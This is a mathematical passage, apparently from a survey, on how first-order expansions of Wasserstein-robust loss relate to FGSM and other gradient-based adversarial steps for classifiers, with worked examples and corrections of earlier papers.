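When p = 2 and the loss near each x is replaced by its linear approximation, moving x a distance t gains at most ‖∇J‖∗t − γt² after subtracting the penalty. This net gain is largest at t = ‖∇J‖∗/(2γ), where it equals ‖∇J‖∗²/(4γ). The expression in braces becomes V(0) + γδ² + Υ²/(4γ), which is smallest at γ = Υ/(2δ), where it equals V(0) + δΥ. With this γ, each input moves by δ‖∇J‖∗/Υ, the same distance as under the map. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, turned this calculation into a proof of the upper bound by tracking the error in the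 linear approximation.

The slope has a similar formula when δ > 0. Bartl and colleagues showed that, for a fixed classifier and under a slightly stronger growth condition, the slope of V at radius δ is the q-average of the gradient norm under a worst distribution at that radius. If there are several worst distributions, the one with the largest average gives the slope as δ increases. For J(x) = x² with all data at 0 and p = 3, a worst distribution puts all its probability at δ. The gradient there is 2δ, which agrees with the derivative of V(δ) = δ².

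### Why the order must exceed one

For p = 1, q is infinite and Υ becomes the largest gradient norm over the data. The expansion can then fail. Let J(x) = min(x², 1), where x is a real number, and put all the data at 0. The gradient at 0 is zero, so Υ = 0. A 1-Wasserstein attacker can move a share δ of the probability from 0 to 1. The average distance moved is δ, and the expected loss rises from 0 to δ. No attack does better, because min(x², 1) never exceeds |x|, so the expected loss can't exceed the average distance moved. Therefore V(δ) = δ for δ up to 1, and its slope at 0 is 1 rather than the 0 given by the expansion.

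For p = 2, the same tactic raises the loss less. Moving a share s of the probability by 1 gives a Wasserstein distance of √s, so a budget of δ moves only a share δ² and raises the expected loss by δ². Moving all the probability by δ gives the same increase. No larger increase is possible, because min(x², 1) never exceeds x², and the budget limits the expected value of x² to δ². So V(δ) = δ², which has slope 0 at zero, in agreement with the theorem. Bartl and colleagues show the failure at p = 1 using the loss x² on the interval from −1 to 1, where it has no corners.

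The same comparison gives V(δ) = δ^p for every p between 1 and 2, and δ² for every larger p.

| Order p | V(0.01) | V(0.01)/0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.0063 | 0.63 |
| 1.5 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 2 or more | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The ratio in the last column tends to zero for every p above 1, but very slowly when p is close to 1. With p = 1.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, it is still 0.25. The example also shows why García Trillos and García Trillos, who prove an error of order δ², require p to be at least 2.

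The proof fails at the last step of the upper bound when q is infinite. The q-average of the gradient norm is then a maximum, so an attacker can raise it by moving even a millionth of the probability to where the loss is steeper. Moving such a small share has little effect on the average when q is finite.

For a finite dataset, the correct slope at p = 1 is the steepest straight-line climb from a data point to any other permitted input:

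K = sup of (J(x′, y) − J(x, y))/‖x′ − x‖ over data points (x, y) and inputs x′ ≠ x.

No attack gains more than K times the average distance it moves the data, so V(δ) is at most V(0) + Kδ. The attacker can get close to this bound by choosing a climb with slope close to K and length d, and moving a share δ/d of the probability along it, which gains nearly Kδ. In the example, the climb between 0 and 1 gives K = 1. In the toy dataset, K = 7 is also the largest gradient, which is why the formula worked there at p = 1.

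A loss is Lipschitz with constant L if it changes by at most L per unit of distance. Gao and colleagues use this constant to bound the slope, which gives V(δ) ≤ V(0) + Lδ. This bound can be loose, as in the example, where L = 2. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) associates p = 1 with a penalty on the Lipschitz constant and p = 2 with a penalty on the gradient. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) works with a budget on the average transport cost and finds the slope from the dual problem. The slope is the smallest penalty per unit of transport cost at which the attacker gains nothing by moving, which is the smallest solution of the dual problem at zero budget.

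In logistic regression, K can be far larger than the gradients at the data. Gao and colleagues proved that, for p = 1 and inputs anywhere in n-dimensional space, the worst-case logistic loss is exactly V(0) + δ‖w‖∗. The slope is ‖w‖∗ even when the model is right and so confident on every training input that all the gradients are tiny. The attacker moves a vanishing share of the probability a very long way into the region where the model is wrong and the loss rises at a rate of nearly ‖w‖∗. An attacker confined to valid pixel values can't move inputs that far, and may gain less.

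### Losses with kinks

Bai and colleagues state the expansion for image classifiers, assuming only that the loss is Lipschitz in the input. They write that the result follows readily from the theorem of Bartl and colleagues and its proof. However, a Lipschitz loss may have kinks, where no gradient exists.

Let J(x) = |x| and put all the data at 0. Moving all the probability by δ raises the expected loss to δ. No attack does better for any p, because J is Lipschitz with constant 1, so V has slope 1. The formula for Υ doesn't apply, because J has no gradient at 0. Deep-learning software usually assigns ReLU a slope of 0 at its kink, so if a network computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the software returns a gradient of 0 there. The resulting estimate of Υ is 0, although the true slope is 1.

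Choosing a different convention for the gradient at the kink would not solve the problem. A gradient of size 1 there would give the correct slope of V for J(x) = |x| but not for J(x) = −|x|. With the data at 0, every move lowers the loss −|x|, so V has slope 0.

The four versions of the theorem compare as follows.

| Source | Orders p | Ground norm | Condition on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartl and colleagues | 1 < p < ∞ | strictly convex | continuous gradient that grows at most like \|x\|^(p−1) |
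| García Trillos and García Trillos | 2 ≤ p ≤ ∞ | any | bounded second derivatives |
| Gao and colleagues, smooth case | 1 + κ ≤ p ≤ ∞ | any | gradient changes by at most a multiple of distance^κ, with 0 < κ ≤ 1 |
| Bai and colleagues | 1 < p ≤ ∞ | any | Lipschitz |

Neither Bartl and colleagues' condition nor Bai and colleagues' implies the other when inputs can be arbitrarily large. The loss x² has a smooth gradient and satisfies the growth condition for p = 2, but it is not Lipschitz on the whole line, while |x| is Lipschitz but not smooth. On a closed and bounded set such as the box of valid images, a continuous gradient makes the loss Lipschitz, so Bartl and colleagues' condition is strictly stronger there.

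ReLU networks fall between these conditions. The cross-entropy loss of such a network is Lipschitz, and it is smooth except where the input to some ReLU unit is exactly zero. Bartl and colleagues extend their theorem to losses of this kind for the ℓ2 norm, provided that the data distribution has a density, which gives zero probability to the inputs where the loss is not smooth. But a training set has no density, since all its probability is on finitely many images.

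For a finite dataset it is enough that the loss is Lipschitz and has a gradient at every data point. The lower bound already needs no more than this. For the upper bound, fix a small number η > 0. Because the loss is differentiable at each data point, there is a distance t₀ such that the linear approximation is wrong by at most η‖v‖ for every step v shorter than t₀. For longer steps the error is at most 2L‖v‖, which is at most 2L‖v‖^p/t₀^(p−1). Averaging over the attack, the total error is at most

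ηδ + 2Lδ^p/t₀^(p−1).

Since p > 1, the second term becomes negligible compared with δ as δ → 0. Because η can be arbitrarily small, the error is o(δ). When p = ∞, the argument is shorter because no step is longer than t₀ once δ is below t₀.

The result of Bai and colleagues therefore holds for a ReLU network as long as no image lies exactly on a kink and the attack may move inputs in every direction. Images rarely lie on a kink by chance, but the architecture can cause it. In a convolutional network without bias terms, a first-layer unit receives an input of exactly zero when its patch of the image is entirely black, which happens for many units when the image is a handwritten digit on a blank background.

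Even then, replacing ‖∇J‖∗ with ρ(x) gives the right slope for any finite dataset and any p > 1, provided the loss is Lipschitz and made of finitely many smooth pieces. Here ρ(x) is the fastest rate, per unit of distance, at which the loss can rise as x starts to move, or zero if every direction lowers it. Where a gradient exists, ρ(x) equals ‖∇J‖∗. At x = 0, ρ(x) is 1 for the loss |x| and 0 for the loss −|x|. The earlier proof still works, with the steepest direction in place of h. Finding that direction at a kink may require comparing several pieces, whereas backpropagation returns only one vector.

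The expansion still holds as δ → 0 when the loss has a kink near an image, but the kink limits the budgets for which the expansion is useful. Let J(x) = max(x, 0), with all the data at −0.001 and p = ∞. The gradient at the data is zero, and V(δ) is zero up to δ = 0.001, but beyond that it rises with slope 1.

### Pixels at the edge of their range

Bai and colleagues take the permitted inputs to be the box [0, 1]^n. An image lies on the boundary of this box if any pixel is fully black or fully white, so practically every MNIST digit lies there. This conflicts with Bartl and colleagues' requirement that the boundary have probability zero.

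The requirement matters even when the loss is linear. Let J(x) = 1 − x on the interval [0, 1], with all the data at 0. The gradient is −1, so Υ = 1. The attacker can raise the loss only by making x negative, which is not permitted, so V(δ) stays at 1 for every δ. The proof of the lower bound fails because its map sends the data outside the permitted set. Bartl and colleagues avoid this by leaving in place any input that lies within √δ of the boundary or that the map would move further than √δ. When the boundary carries no probability, the share of such inputs tends to zero as δ does, so the slope does not change.

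One remedy is to allow every vector in n-dimensional space as an input, since a network can process pixel values outside the usual range. Υ is then the correct slope for this more powerful attacker, and an upper bound on the slope for an attacker who must produce valid images. The other remedy is to keep the box and let ρ(x) count only steps that stay inside it. For the ℓ∞ norm, the sum ‖∇J‖₁ then omits every derivative whose sign would push a pixel out of range. For a two-pixel image (0, 0.5) with gradient (−3, 4), the rate falls from 7 to 4, because the first pixel is already black and can't be darkened. Attack software produces the same restricted step when it clips the altered pixels to [0, 1].

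## From the expansion to the gradient-sign step

As Bai and colleagues observed, the worst-case map x ↦ x + δ h(∇J) (‖∇J‖∗/Υ)^(q−1) becomes FGSM when p and r are both infinite.

With p = ∞, q is 1 and the last factor disappears, so every input with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly δ.

With r = ∞, the dual norm is ℓ1 and h is the sign function. The map is therefore

x ↦ x + δ sgn(∇J),

which is FGSM. With q = 1, the sensitivity Υ is an ordinary average, and the expansion becomes

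V(δ) = V(0) + δ E_P[‖∇J‖₁] + o(δ).

FGSM requires both p = ∞ and r = ∞. With p = ∞ and r = 2, every input moves a distance δ, but along its gradient. With p = 2 and r = ∞, every input moves along the sign vector of its gradient, but inputs with larger gradients move further. Goodfellow and colleagues chose r = ∞ explicitly when they limited the change to each pixel, and p = ∞ implicitly by giving every image the same budget.

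### How the step changes with p and r

For the ℓ_r norm with r strictly between 1 and ∞, Bartl and colleagues give a formula for h. Substituting it into the map shows that coordinate i of an input with gradient g changes by

δ sgn(g_i) · (|g_i|/‖g‖_s)^(s−1) · (‖g‖_s/Υ)^(q−1),

where 1/r + 1/s = 1. The factor with exponent s − 1 divides the movement among the pixels of one image, and the factor with exponent q − 1 divides it among images. Since s − 1 = 1/(r − 1) and q − 1 = 1/(p − 1), both exponents fall to zero as r and p grow, and the movement becomes more even. Suppose that one derivative in an image is four times as large as another. Its pixel moves four times as far when r = 2, about 1.4 times as far when r = 5, and equally far when r = ∞. The same ratios apply to two images when one has four times the gradient norm of the other and p takes these values.

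| p | r | Change to an input with gradient g | Sensitivity Υ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | ∞ | δ sgn(g) | mean of ‖g‖₁ |
| ∞ | 2 | δ g/‖g‖₂ | mean of ‖g‖₂ |
| ∞ | 1 | δ in the coordinate with the largest derivative, with that derivative's sign | mean of ‖g‖∞ |
| 2 | 2 | δ g/Υ | root mean square of ‖g‖₂ |
| 2 | ∞ | δ sgn(g) ‖g‖₁/Υ | root mean square of ‖g‖₁ |

For p = ∞ and r = 2, the attacker normalises each gradient separately, so an image with a tiny gradient moves as far as any other. For p = r = 2, the attacker multiplies every raw gradient in the dataset by the same constant, δ/Υ, so an image with a tiny gradient hardly moves.

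Whenever p = r, the powers of ‖g‖_s cancel, and the change to a pixel depends only on its own derivative and the constant Υ. This happens because the average of ‖v‖_r^r over the dataset is a sum over all the pixels of all the images, so the attacker can treat the dataset as one long image. FGSM is the limiting case in which every pixel of every image has its own bound. The attacker then needs only the sign of a pixel's derivative to decide how to change it.

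Suppose two inputs have gradients (0.6, −0.4) and (3, 4), and δ = 0.1. With r = ∞, the relevant gradient norms are 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 and 3 + 4 = 7. These match the slopes in the toy dataset, so Υ is again 4 for p = ∞ and 5 for p = 2. Each input here has two pixels, so the steps and gains also depend on the ground norm.

| p | r | Change where g = (0.6, −0.4) | Change where g = (3, 4) | First-order gain |
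|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | ∞ | (0.1, −0.1) | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.4 |
| 2 | ∞ | (0.02, −0.02) | (0.14, 0.14) | 0.5 |
| ∞ | 2 | (0.083, −0.055) | (0.06, 0.08) | 0.286 |
| 2 | 2 | (0.017, −0.011) | (0.084, 0.112) | 0.357 |
| ∞ | 1 | (0.1, 0) | (0, 0.1) | 0.23 |

For a given ground norm, the advantage of p = 2 over p = ∞ depends only on how much the gradient norms vary across the data. If their standard deviation is c times their mean, the first-order gain for p = 2 is √(1 + c²) times the gain for p = ∞. In the example with r = ∞, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 3, so the ratio is √(1 + 9/16) = 1.25. If all the gradient norms were equal, the ratio would be 1 and the map for p = 2 and r = ∞ would be FGSM.

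The difference is greatest when most inputs have zero gradient. Suppose a share β of the inputs have gradient norm G and the rest have gradient zero. FGSM moves the first group by δ and can't use the others' budget to move it further, so the gain is βδG. For finite p, the map moves the first group by δβ^(−1/p). When β = 0.1 and p = 2, this distance is about 3.2δ, and the gain rises from 0.1δG to about 0.32δG.

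*Distributionally Robust Optimization* gives an exact result of this kind for a linear loss and an adversary who tries to raise the average of the worst fraction β of the losses, known in finance as the conditional value at risk. A worst-case distribution shifts exactly that fraction of the data by δβ^(−1/p) and leaves the rest in place.

### An exact check in linear regression

Linear regression makes it possible to compare p = ∞ and p = 2 without any approximation. Let e = y − w·x be the error of a linear prediction, and let the loss be e². The input gradient is −2ew, and its dual norm is 2|e|‖w‖∗. An attacker who moves x by at most δ can increase |e| by exactly δ‖w‖∗, so for p = ∞ the worst-case value is

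E_P[(|e| + δ‖w‖∗)²] = E_P[e²] + 2δ‖w‖∗ E_P[|e|] + δ²‖w‖∗².

For p = 2, an earlier result that Bartl and colleagues quote gives

(√E_P[e²] + δ‖w‖∗)² = E_P[e²] + 2δ‖w‖∗ √E_P[e²] + δ²‖w‖∗².

In both cases the coefficient of δ is Υ, as the expansion predicts. The δ² terms are identical, so the two attackers differ only in the first-order term.

Errors of 1 and 7 with ‖w‖₁ = 0.5 give the same gradient norms, 1 and 7, as the two-input example. With δ = 0.1, the first-order gains are 0.4 for p = ∞ and 0.5 for p = 2, while the exact gains are 0.4025 and 0.5025.

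No comparison is possible for p below 2. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (2026) excludes these orders because the squared loss grows faster than the transport cost, which makes the worst-case loss infinite.

### A direct proof for FGSM

FGSM violates two assumptions of Bartl and colleagues' theorem, because its order p is infinite and its ground norm is not strictly convex. Bai and colleagues allow both but do not prove these cases separately. The version by García Trillos and García Trillos covers FGSM, but it requires bounded second derivatives, which ReLU networks generally lack.

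For a finite dataset with p = ∞, the earlier argument for Lipschitz losses becomes simpler and no longer needs the Lipschitz condition. V(δ) is then the average of M_i(δ), the largest loss within δ of the input x_i, so expanding each M_i(δ) separately is enough.

Let g be the gradient at x_i, and fix a small number η > 0. Because the loss is differentiable at x_i, there is a length t_i such that every step v with ‖v‖∞ ≤ t_i satisfies

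|J(x_i + v, y_i) − J(x_i, y_i) − g·v| ≤ η‖v‖∞.

Now let δ be at most t_i. Two bounds on M_i(δ) follow.

- For any step v with ‖v‖∞ ≤ δ, the product g·v is at most δ‖g‖₁. The loss after the step is therefore at most J(x_i, y_i) + δ‖g‖₁ + ηδ.
- For the sign step v = δ sgn(g), the product g·v equals δ‖g‖₁. The loss after this step is therefore at least J(x_i, y_i) + δ‖g‖₁ − ηδ.

So M_i(δ) differs from J(x_i, y_i) + δ‖g‖₁ by at most ηδ. Once δ is below the smallest of the lengths t_i, this holds for every input in the dataset, and averaging gives

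|V(δ) − V(0) − δ E_P[‖∇J‖₁]| ≤ ηδ.

Since η can be arbitrarily small, the error is o(δ). The second bound also shows that the average loss on the FGSM-altered dataset is within o(δ) of V(δ). This average loss can't exceed V(δ), because the altered dataset lies in the Wasserstein ball.

A distribution over infinitely many inputs may have no smallest t_i. Assuming that the loss is Lipschitz with constant L solves this problem. For each input, the error divided by δ tends to zero and never exceeds L in size, so its average also tends to zero by the dominated convergence theorem.

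One can also reach FGSM's case from the theorem of Bartl and colleagues as they state it, provided that the loss and the data meet its other conditions. A step whose coordinates are all at most δ in size has an ℓ_r norm of at most n^(1/r)δ. Every distribution that FGSM's attacker may choose therefore lies in the p-Wasserstein ball with ground norm ℓ_r and radius n^(1/r)δ. When p and r are finite, the theorem applies to this larger ball, and it follows that the slope of V in FGSM's case is at most

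n^(1/r) (E_P[‖∇J‖_s^q])^(1/q).

For a finite dataset, this bound tends to E_P[‖∇J‖₁] as p and r go to infinity. The factor n^(1/r) approaches 1 even for large images. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 coordinates, it is 1.08 at r = 100. The sign step gives the matching lower bound.

Softening the attacker's problem for p = ∞ also produces gradient norms. Wang, Gao and Xie (2024), in *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning*, note that this problem is often computationally intractable and add a penalty based on a φ-divergence, one of a family of measures that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence. As the radius and the strength of the penalty change together, the problem becomes asymptotically equivalent to ordinary training with an added term. Depending on the scaling, the term is a gradient norm, a variance or a smoothed gradient norm between the two. The gradient-norm case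 resembles FGSM's expansion.

### When several steps are equally good

Bai and colleagues describe h as uniquely determined, but for the ℓ∞ norm this is true only when no coordinate of the gradient is zero. Suppose the gradient is (3, 0) and δ = 0.1. The first coordinate should move by 0.1, but the second can move by any amount between −0.1 and 0.1 without affecting the first-order gain of 0.3. The best steps therefore form one side of the square of permitted steps. FGSM uses the midpoint of that side, (0.1, 0), because sgn(0) = 0.

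Ties arise under the ℓ1 norm when two coordinates share the largest derivative. With gradient (3, 3), the attacker can put the whole budget of 0.1 into either coordinate or split it between them, and the first-order gain is 0.3 in every case. A strictly convex norm rules out such ties. If two different steps of length δ were both best, the step halfway between them would have the same first-order gain but be shorter than δ. Lengthening it to δ would increase the gain, which is a contradiction.

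*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (2026) describes the direction of the worst-case shift as any unit vector that attains the dual norm, which allows for ties. The same wording would correct the statement for image classifiers.

Steps that raise the loss equally to first order can still raise it by different amounts. Let J(x) = 3x₁ + x₂², with the data at (0, 0) and δ = 0.1. The gradient is (3, 0), so the FGSM step is (0.1, 0), which raises the loss by 0.3. The steps (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1) raise it by 0.31. The extra 0.01 is δ², so it does not affect the slope of V at zero.

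The sign function is also discontinuous. If the gradient changes from (3, 0.001) to (3, −0.001), the sign step jumps from (0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, −0.1), although its first-order gain remains 0.3001. Choosing the wrong sign for coordinate i reduces the first-order gain by only 2δ|g_i|, which is 0.0002 here. A small change in the gradient can flip a sign only when that coordinate's derivative is close to zero, and the wrong sign then makes little difference to the gain. The expansion of V therefore does not require strict convexity.

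Continuity of h matters more for how a model's best parameters change with δ, because h itself appears in Bartl and colleagues' formula for that change. One of their examples is the square-root lasso, a form of linear regression that penalises the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. Here h is again the sign function, this time applied to the regression coefficients. They note in a footnote that their formula still holds because none of the coefficients is zero.

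The flat faces of the ℓ∞ ball also cause difficulty for methods that penalise the distance between the original and perturbed inputs. With the ℓ2 norm, subtracting a large enough multiple of the squared distance from a smooth loss gives a function that is concave in the perturbed input, so its maximum is easy to find. Sinha and colleagues point out that the ℓ∞ norm does not add curvature in every direction. Once one pixel has moved by 0.1, moving the others by up to 0.1 does not increase the penalty, so the penalty does not remove any upward curvature of the loss in those pixels.

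### An optimal step with an inexact estimate

FGSM can find the worst input even when the first-order estimate of the resulting loss is wrong. For example, a logistic model with w = (2, −1) and b = 0 gives the input x = (1, 0.5), with label y = +1, a score w·x of 1.5 and a loss of log(1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 0.201. The model gives the wrong label a probability of about 0.182, so the input gradient is −0.182 × (2, −1), or about (−0.365, 0.182), with an ℓ1 norm of about 0.547.

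With δ = 0.1, the sign step changes the input to (0.9, 0.6) and lowers the score to 1.2. The loss becomes log(1 + exp(−1.2)), which is about 0.263. The first-order estimate is 0.201 + 0.1 × 0.547, or about 0.256.

No other step within the budget does more damage, because FGSM is exact for logistic regression. *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls* (2024) derives the exact worst-case loss for a norm-bounded perturbation. For b = 0, it is

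log(1 + exp(−y w·x + δ‖w‖∗)).

In the example, the exponent is −1.5 + 0.1 × 3 = −1.2, exactly the value that the sign step produces.

The estimate is too low because the logistic loss is convex in x and so lies above its linear approximation. The attack raises the loss by about 0.062, while the estimate predicts 0.055. The gap is much wider at δ = 0.5, where the sign step takes the input to the decision boundary. The loss there is log 2, or about 0.693, but the estimate is only 0.475. The sign step is still the best one available. For a concave loss the estimate is too high, since no step can raise the loss by more than the linear approximation predicts.

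The signs of a logistic model's input gradient are the same at every point. FGSM is optimal for this model's loss and for any other differentiable loss whose partial derivatives keep their signs throughout the box of permitted inputs. Moving each coordinate in the direction of its partial derivative's sign then increases the loss, whatever the values of the other coordinates, so the loss is largest at the corner that FGSM reaches.

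Neural networks have no such guarantee, because changing one pixel can reverse the effect of changing another. Let J(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ − 30x₁x₂, with the data point at (0, 0) and δ = 0.1. The gradient there is (2, 1), so FGSM moves the input to (0.1, 0.1), and the expansion predicts that the loss will rise by 0.3. The actual loss at (0.1, 0.1) is 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.3 = 0, the same as at the start. The worst permitted input is (0.1, −0.1), where the loss is 0.4. The derivative with respect to x₂ is 1 − 30x₁, which turns negative once x₁ passes 1/30, so an attacker who takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one reaches this input.

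## How the recovered problem is stated in the literature

For p = ∞, the first-order worst case splits into one small problem per input:

maximise ∇J·u over all steps u with ‖u‖ ≤ δ.

The largest value in the recovered problem is δ‖∇J‖∗, and for the ℓ∞ norm the FGSM step attains it. Three groups published the problem in 2015 and solved it for several norms, without using any distance between distributions. Later authors derived it from Wasserstein robust optimisation, often using the same letters for different quantities.

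### Robust optimisation in 2015

Robust optimisation, an older relative of the distributional theory, assigns each uncertain quantity a set of possible values and prepares for the worst one. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, applied this idea to neural networks. They gave every training input x_i its own uncertainty set U_i and proposed to choose θ by solving

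min over θ of Σ max { J_θ(x′, y_i) : x′ in U_i }.

If each U_i is a ball of radius δ, this is the saddle-point problem that Madry and colleagues later made standard. Shaham and colleagues considered the exact inner maximum intractable, so they replaced the loss with its first-order Taylor expansion around x_i. Maximising this expansion over ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 balls gives the steps already described, and they noted that the ℓ∞ step is FGSM. With the ℓ1 step, they made a convolutional network misclassify some MNIST digits by changing a single pixel.

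Shaham and colleagues also considered uncertainty sets other than balls. In one case, images lie on a smooth low-dimensional surface and the attacker must stay on it. To first order, the attacker can move only along the surface's tangent space at x, so the best ℓ2 step follows the projection of the gradient onto that space. If the gradient is (3, 4) and the tangent direction is (1, 0), the best step of length δ is (δ, 0), which raises the loss by 3δ. Without the surface constraint, the best step would raise it by 5δ.

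Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, derived the step for every ℓ_r norm with r strictly between 1 and ∞, which is the map given earlier with p = ∞. They used a Lagrange multiplier, a number λ that prices the constraint. Let g be the gradient and v the best step, which uses the whole budget. At v, the gradient of the objective must be λ times the gradient of the norm:

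g_i = λ sgn(v_i) (|v_i|/δ)^(r−1).

Take absolute values, raise both sides to the power s = r/(r − 1) and sum over i. The right-hand side becomes λ^s, because the terms (|v_i|/δ)^r add up to 1. So λ = ‖g‖_s, and solving for v_i gives

v_i = δ sgn(g_i) (|g_i|/‖g‖_s)^(1/(r−1)).

FGSM is recovered in the limit r → ∞. The multiplier is the dual norm of the gradient, which is also the rate at which the attacker's gain grows with δ.

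Substituting the step into the linearised loss gives J(x) + δ‖∇J‖_s, which Lyu and colleagues proposed to minimise in training. Its average over the data is V(0) + δΥ for p = ∞. They had therefore already published the first-order value of the pointwise problem, though without a bound on its error.

Lyu and colleagues thought FGSM's ℓ1 gradient penalty was unnatural because it does not treat all directions equally, and they preferred r = 2. Their evidence is thin. On unaltered MNIST digits, a maxout network trained with r = 2 had a test error of 0.78%, against 0.84% for r = ∞. Goodfellow and colleagues later also reached 0.78%, after changing the architecture and the rule for stopping training. In a convolutional maxout network, the errors for r = 2 and r = ∞ were 0.39% and 0.41% respectively, a difference of two digits in 10,000.

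The formula that Lyu and colleagues give for r = 1 is wrong because it puts the whole budget into the coordinate with the largest derivative. It should choose the coordinate whose derivative is largest in absolute value and step in the direction of that derivative's sign. For g = (3, −4) and δ = 0.1, the printed formula gives the step (0.1, 0) and a gain of 0.3, while the correct step, (0, −0.1), gains 0.4.

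Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, linearised the probability of the true class instead of the loss. Let α be this probability and H its gradient with respect to the input. Cross-entropy is −log α, so ∇J = −H/α, which points in the opposite direction to H. The step that most reduces the linearised probability is therefore also the one that most increases the linearised loss, whichever norm bounds the step.

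The printed solution has a sign error here too. For the ℓ∞ norm it is δ sgn(H), but the FGSM step is −δ sgn(H). In the earlier logistic example with w = (2, −1) and x = (1, 0.5), the printed step would move the input to (1.1, 0.4) and lower the loss from 0.201 to 0.153.

Huang and colleagues also reversed the problem and looked for the shortest step that makes some rival class j overtake the true class y in the linearised network. Its length is

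(α_y − α_j)/‖H_j − H_y‖∗,

and the attack chooses the rival for which this is smallest. With two classes the step has the same direction as before, because the probabilities add up to 1 and so H_j = −H_y. With ten classes the direction can differ, and finding it requires the gradient of every class's probability.

They compared the attacks on LeNet, a small convolutional network, using MNIST digits and steps of ℓ2 length 1.5. Accuracy was 80.8% under sign steps, 51.9% under gradient steps and 50.1% under the shortest-step method. But fixing the ℓ2 length puts the sign step at a disadvantage, because its first-order gain is then 1.5‖g‖₁/√n, which can't exceed the gradient step's 1.5‖g‖₂.

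### A penalty in place of the ball

Sinha and colleagues state the linearised problem for a general norm and identify its ℓ∞ case as FGSM. They call this approach a heuristic, since it may miss the worst perturbation. Their own method charges the attacker for movement. Let c(x′, x) be the cost of moving one unit of probability from x to x′, and let W_c(Q, P) be the lowest total cost of turning P into Q. For a price γ ≥ 0, the attacker solves

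sup over Q of { E_Q[J] − γW_c(Q, P) } = E_P[φ_γ],

where φ_γ(x, y) = sup over x′ of { J(x′, y) − γc(x′, x) }.

Each input again has its own problem, but with a penalty instead of a limit. Strong duality connects this to a ball of radius ρ:

sup { E_Q[J] : W_c(Q, P) ≤ ρ } = inf over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + E_P[φ_γ] }.

Here inf denotes the infimum, or greatest lower bound. W_c is defined without a root, so when the cost is ‖x′ − x‖², the radius ρ equals δ². The formula is then the p = 2 case of the duality theorem used earlier to obtain Υ.

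One direction of the equality has a short proof. By the definition of φ_γ, J(x′, y) ≤ φ_γ(x, y) + γc(x′, x) for every x′. Averaging over the optimal coupling of P with any Q in the ball gives E_Q[J] ≤ E_P[φ_γ] + γρ, for every γ.

For the other half, suppose that for some penalty weight γ the best penalised attack has transport cost exactly ρ and produces the distribution Q_γ. Then E[J] under Q_γ equals E_P[φ_γ] + γρ, so Q_γ attains the upper bound and is a worst-case distribution in the ball. The transport cost may jump past ρ as γ changes. At the γ where it jumps, the attacker can mix an attack whose transport cost is below ρ with one whose transport cost is above it, so that the average is exactly ρ. This works even when the loss is not concave in x, because E_Q[J] is linear in Q.

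Sinha and colleagues state the theorem for continuous losses and costs. In *New Perspectives on Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Shafiee, Aolaritei and colleagues (2023) give a version for upper semicontinuous losses that allows infinite costs, so it directly covers the rule against changing labels. They note that even checking whether a distribution lies in the ball is #P-hard, a form of difficulty associated with counting problems. The dual is a convex problem in the single unknown γ, but it requires computing φ_γ, which is NP-hard for neural networks with ReLU units.

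Shafiee and colleagues also distinguish two adversaries. The first responds to a given classifier, as FGSM does. The second chooses a distribution that is hard for every classifier, even one designed with knowledge of that distribution. In their image-classification experiments, the first adversary's images fooled only the algorithm, while the second's could also fool people.

For the ℓ2 norm with a squared cost, the linearised penalty problem gives the step ∇J/(2γ). Substituting γ = Υ/(2δ), the value found earlier from the dual, gives δ∇J/Υ, which is the step for p = r = 2.

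In the earlier example with gradients (0.6, −0.4) and (3, 4), Υ is about 3.57 for p = r = 2. With δ = 0.1, the corresponding Lagrange multiplier is about 17.9. Dividing both gradients by twice this multiplier gives the steps (0.017, −0.011) and (0.084, 0.112), as before.

Without the linear approximation, the best step satisfies u = ∇J(x + u)/(2γ), with the gradient taken at x + u instead of at x. For J(x) = x + x², with the data at 0 and γ = 11, the linearised step is 1/22, or about 0.045, and the exact step is 1/20, or 0.05. In this example, if γ is 1 or less, the loss outgrows the penalty and φ_γ is infinite. Sinha and colleagues therefore choose γ large enough to make the penalised loss strongly concave, and then measure how much budget the attack has used.

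Staib and Jegelka objected that no closed formula gives the penalty weight γ for a desired budget δ. To first order, γ = Υ/(2δ) is such a formula, although computing Υ requires a gradient for every input. They also pointed out that an ℓ∞ penalty usually depends on only one coordinate at a time, the one that has moved furthest, so a few iterations of their penalised method would update only a few pixels.

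The linearised problem with a squared ℓ∞ penalty has a simple solution, sgn(∇J)‖∇J‖₁/(2γ). This step points in the same direction as the FGSM step but is longer for inputs with larger gradients, so no single value of γ reproduces FGSM on a dataset whose gradients have different ℓ₁ norms. Setting γ = Υ/(2δ) gives the step for p = 2 and r = ∞.

FGSM corresponds to a transport cost that is zero for moves of length up to δ and infinite for longer ones. Shafiee and colleagues similarly use infinite costs to keep probability inside a chosen set around each data point. With this cost, φ_γ is the largest loss within δ of x for any value of γ, and the infimum in the dual is at γ = 0. The dual then reduces to the average of these largest losses, each found separately, which is the equality for p = ∞.

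### The same letters for different quantities

Sinha et al. and Bai et al. both associate FGSM with p = ∞, but they define p differently. Sinha et al. use p for the ground norm, and their formula already limits each input separately. Bai et al. use p for the Wasserstein order, and FGSM also requires r = ∞.

| Source | Ground norm | Norm of the gradient | Wasserstein order | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
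| Shaham and colleagues | ρ | no symbol | none | r |
| Lyu and colleagues | ℓ_p | ℓ_p* | none | σ |
| Huang and colleagues | ‖·‖ | ‖·‖∗ | none | c |
| Sinha and colleagues | ℓ_p | ‖·‖∗ | 2, if the cost is a squared norm | ε for one input, ρ for the ball |
| Staib and Jegelka | ℓ_q | no symbol | p | ε |
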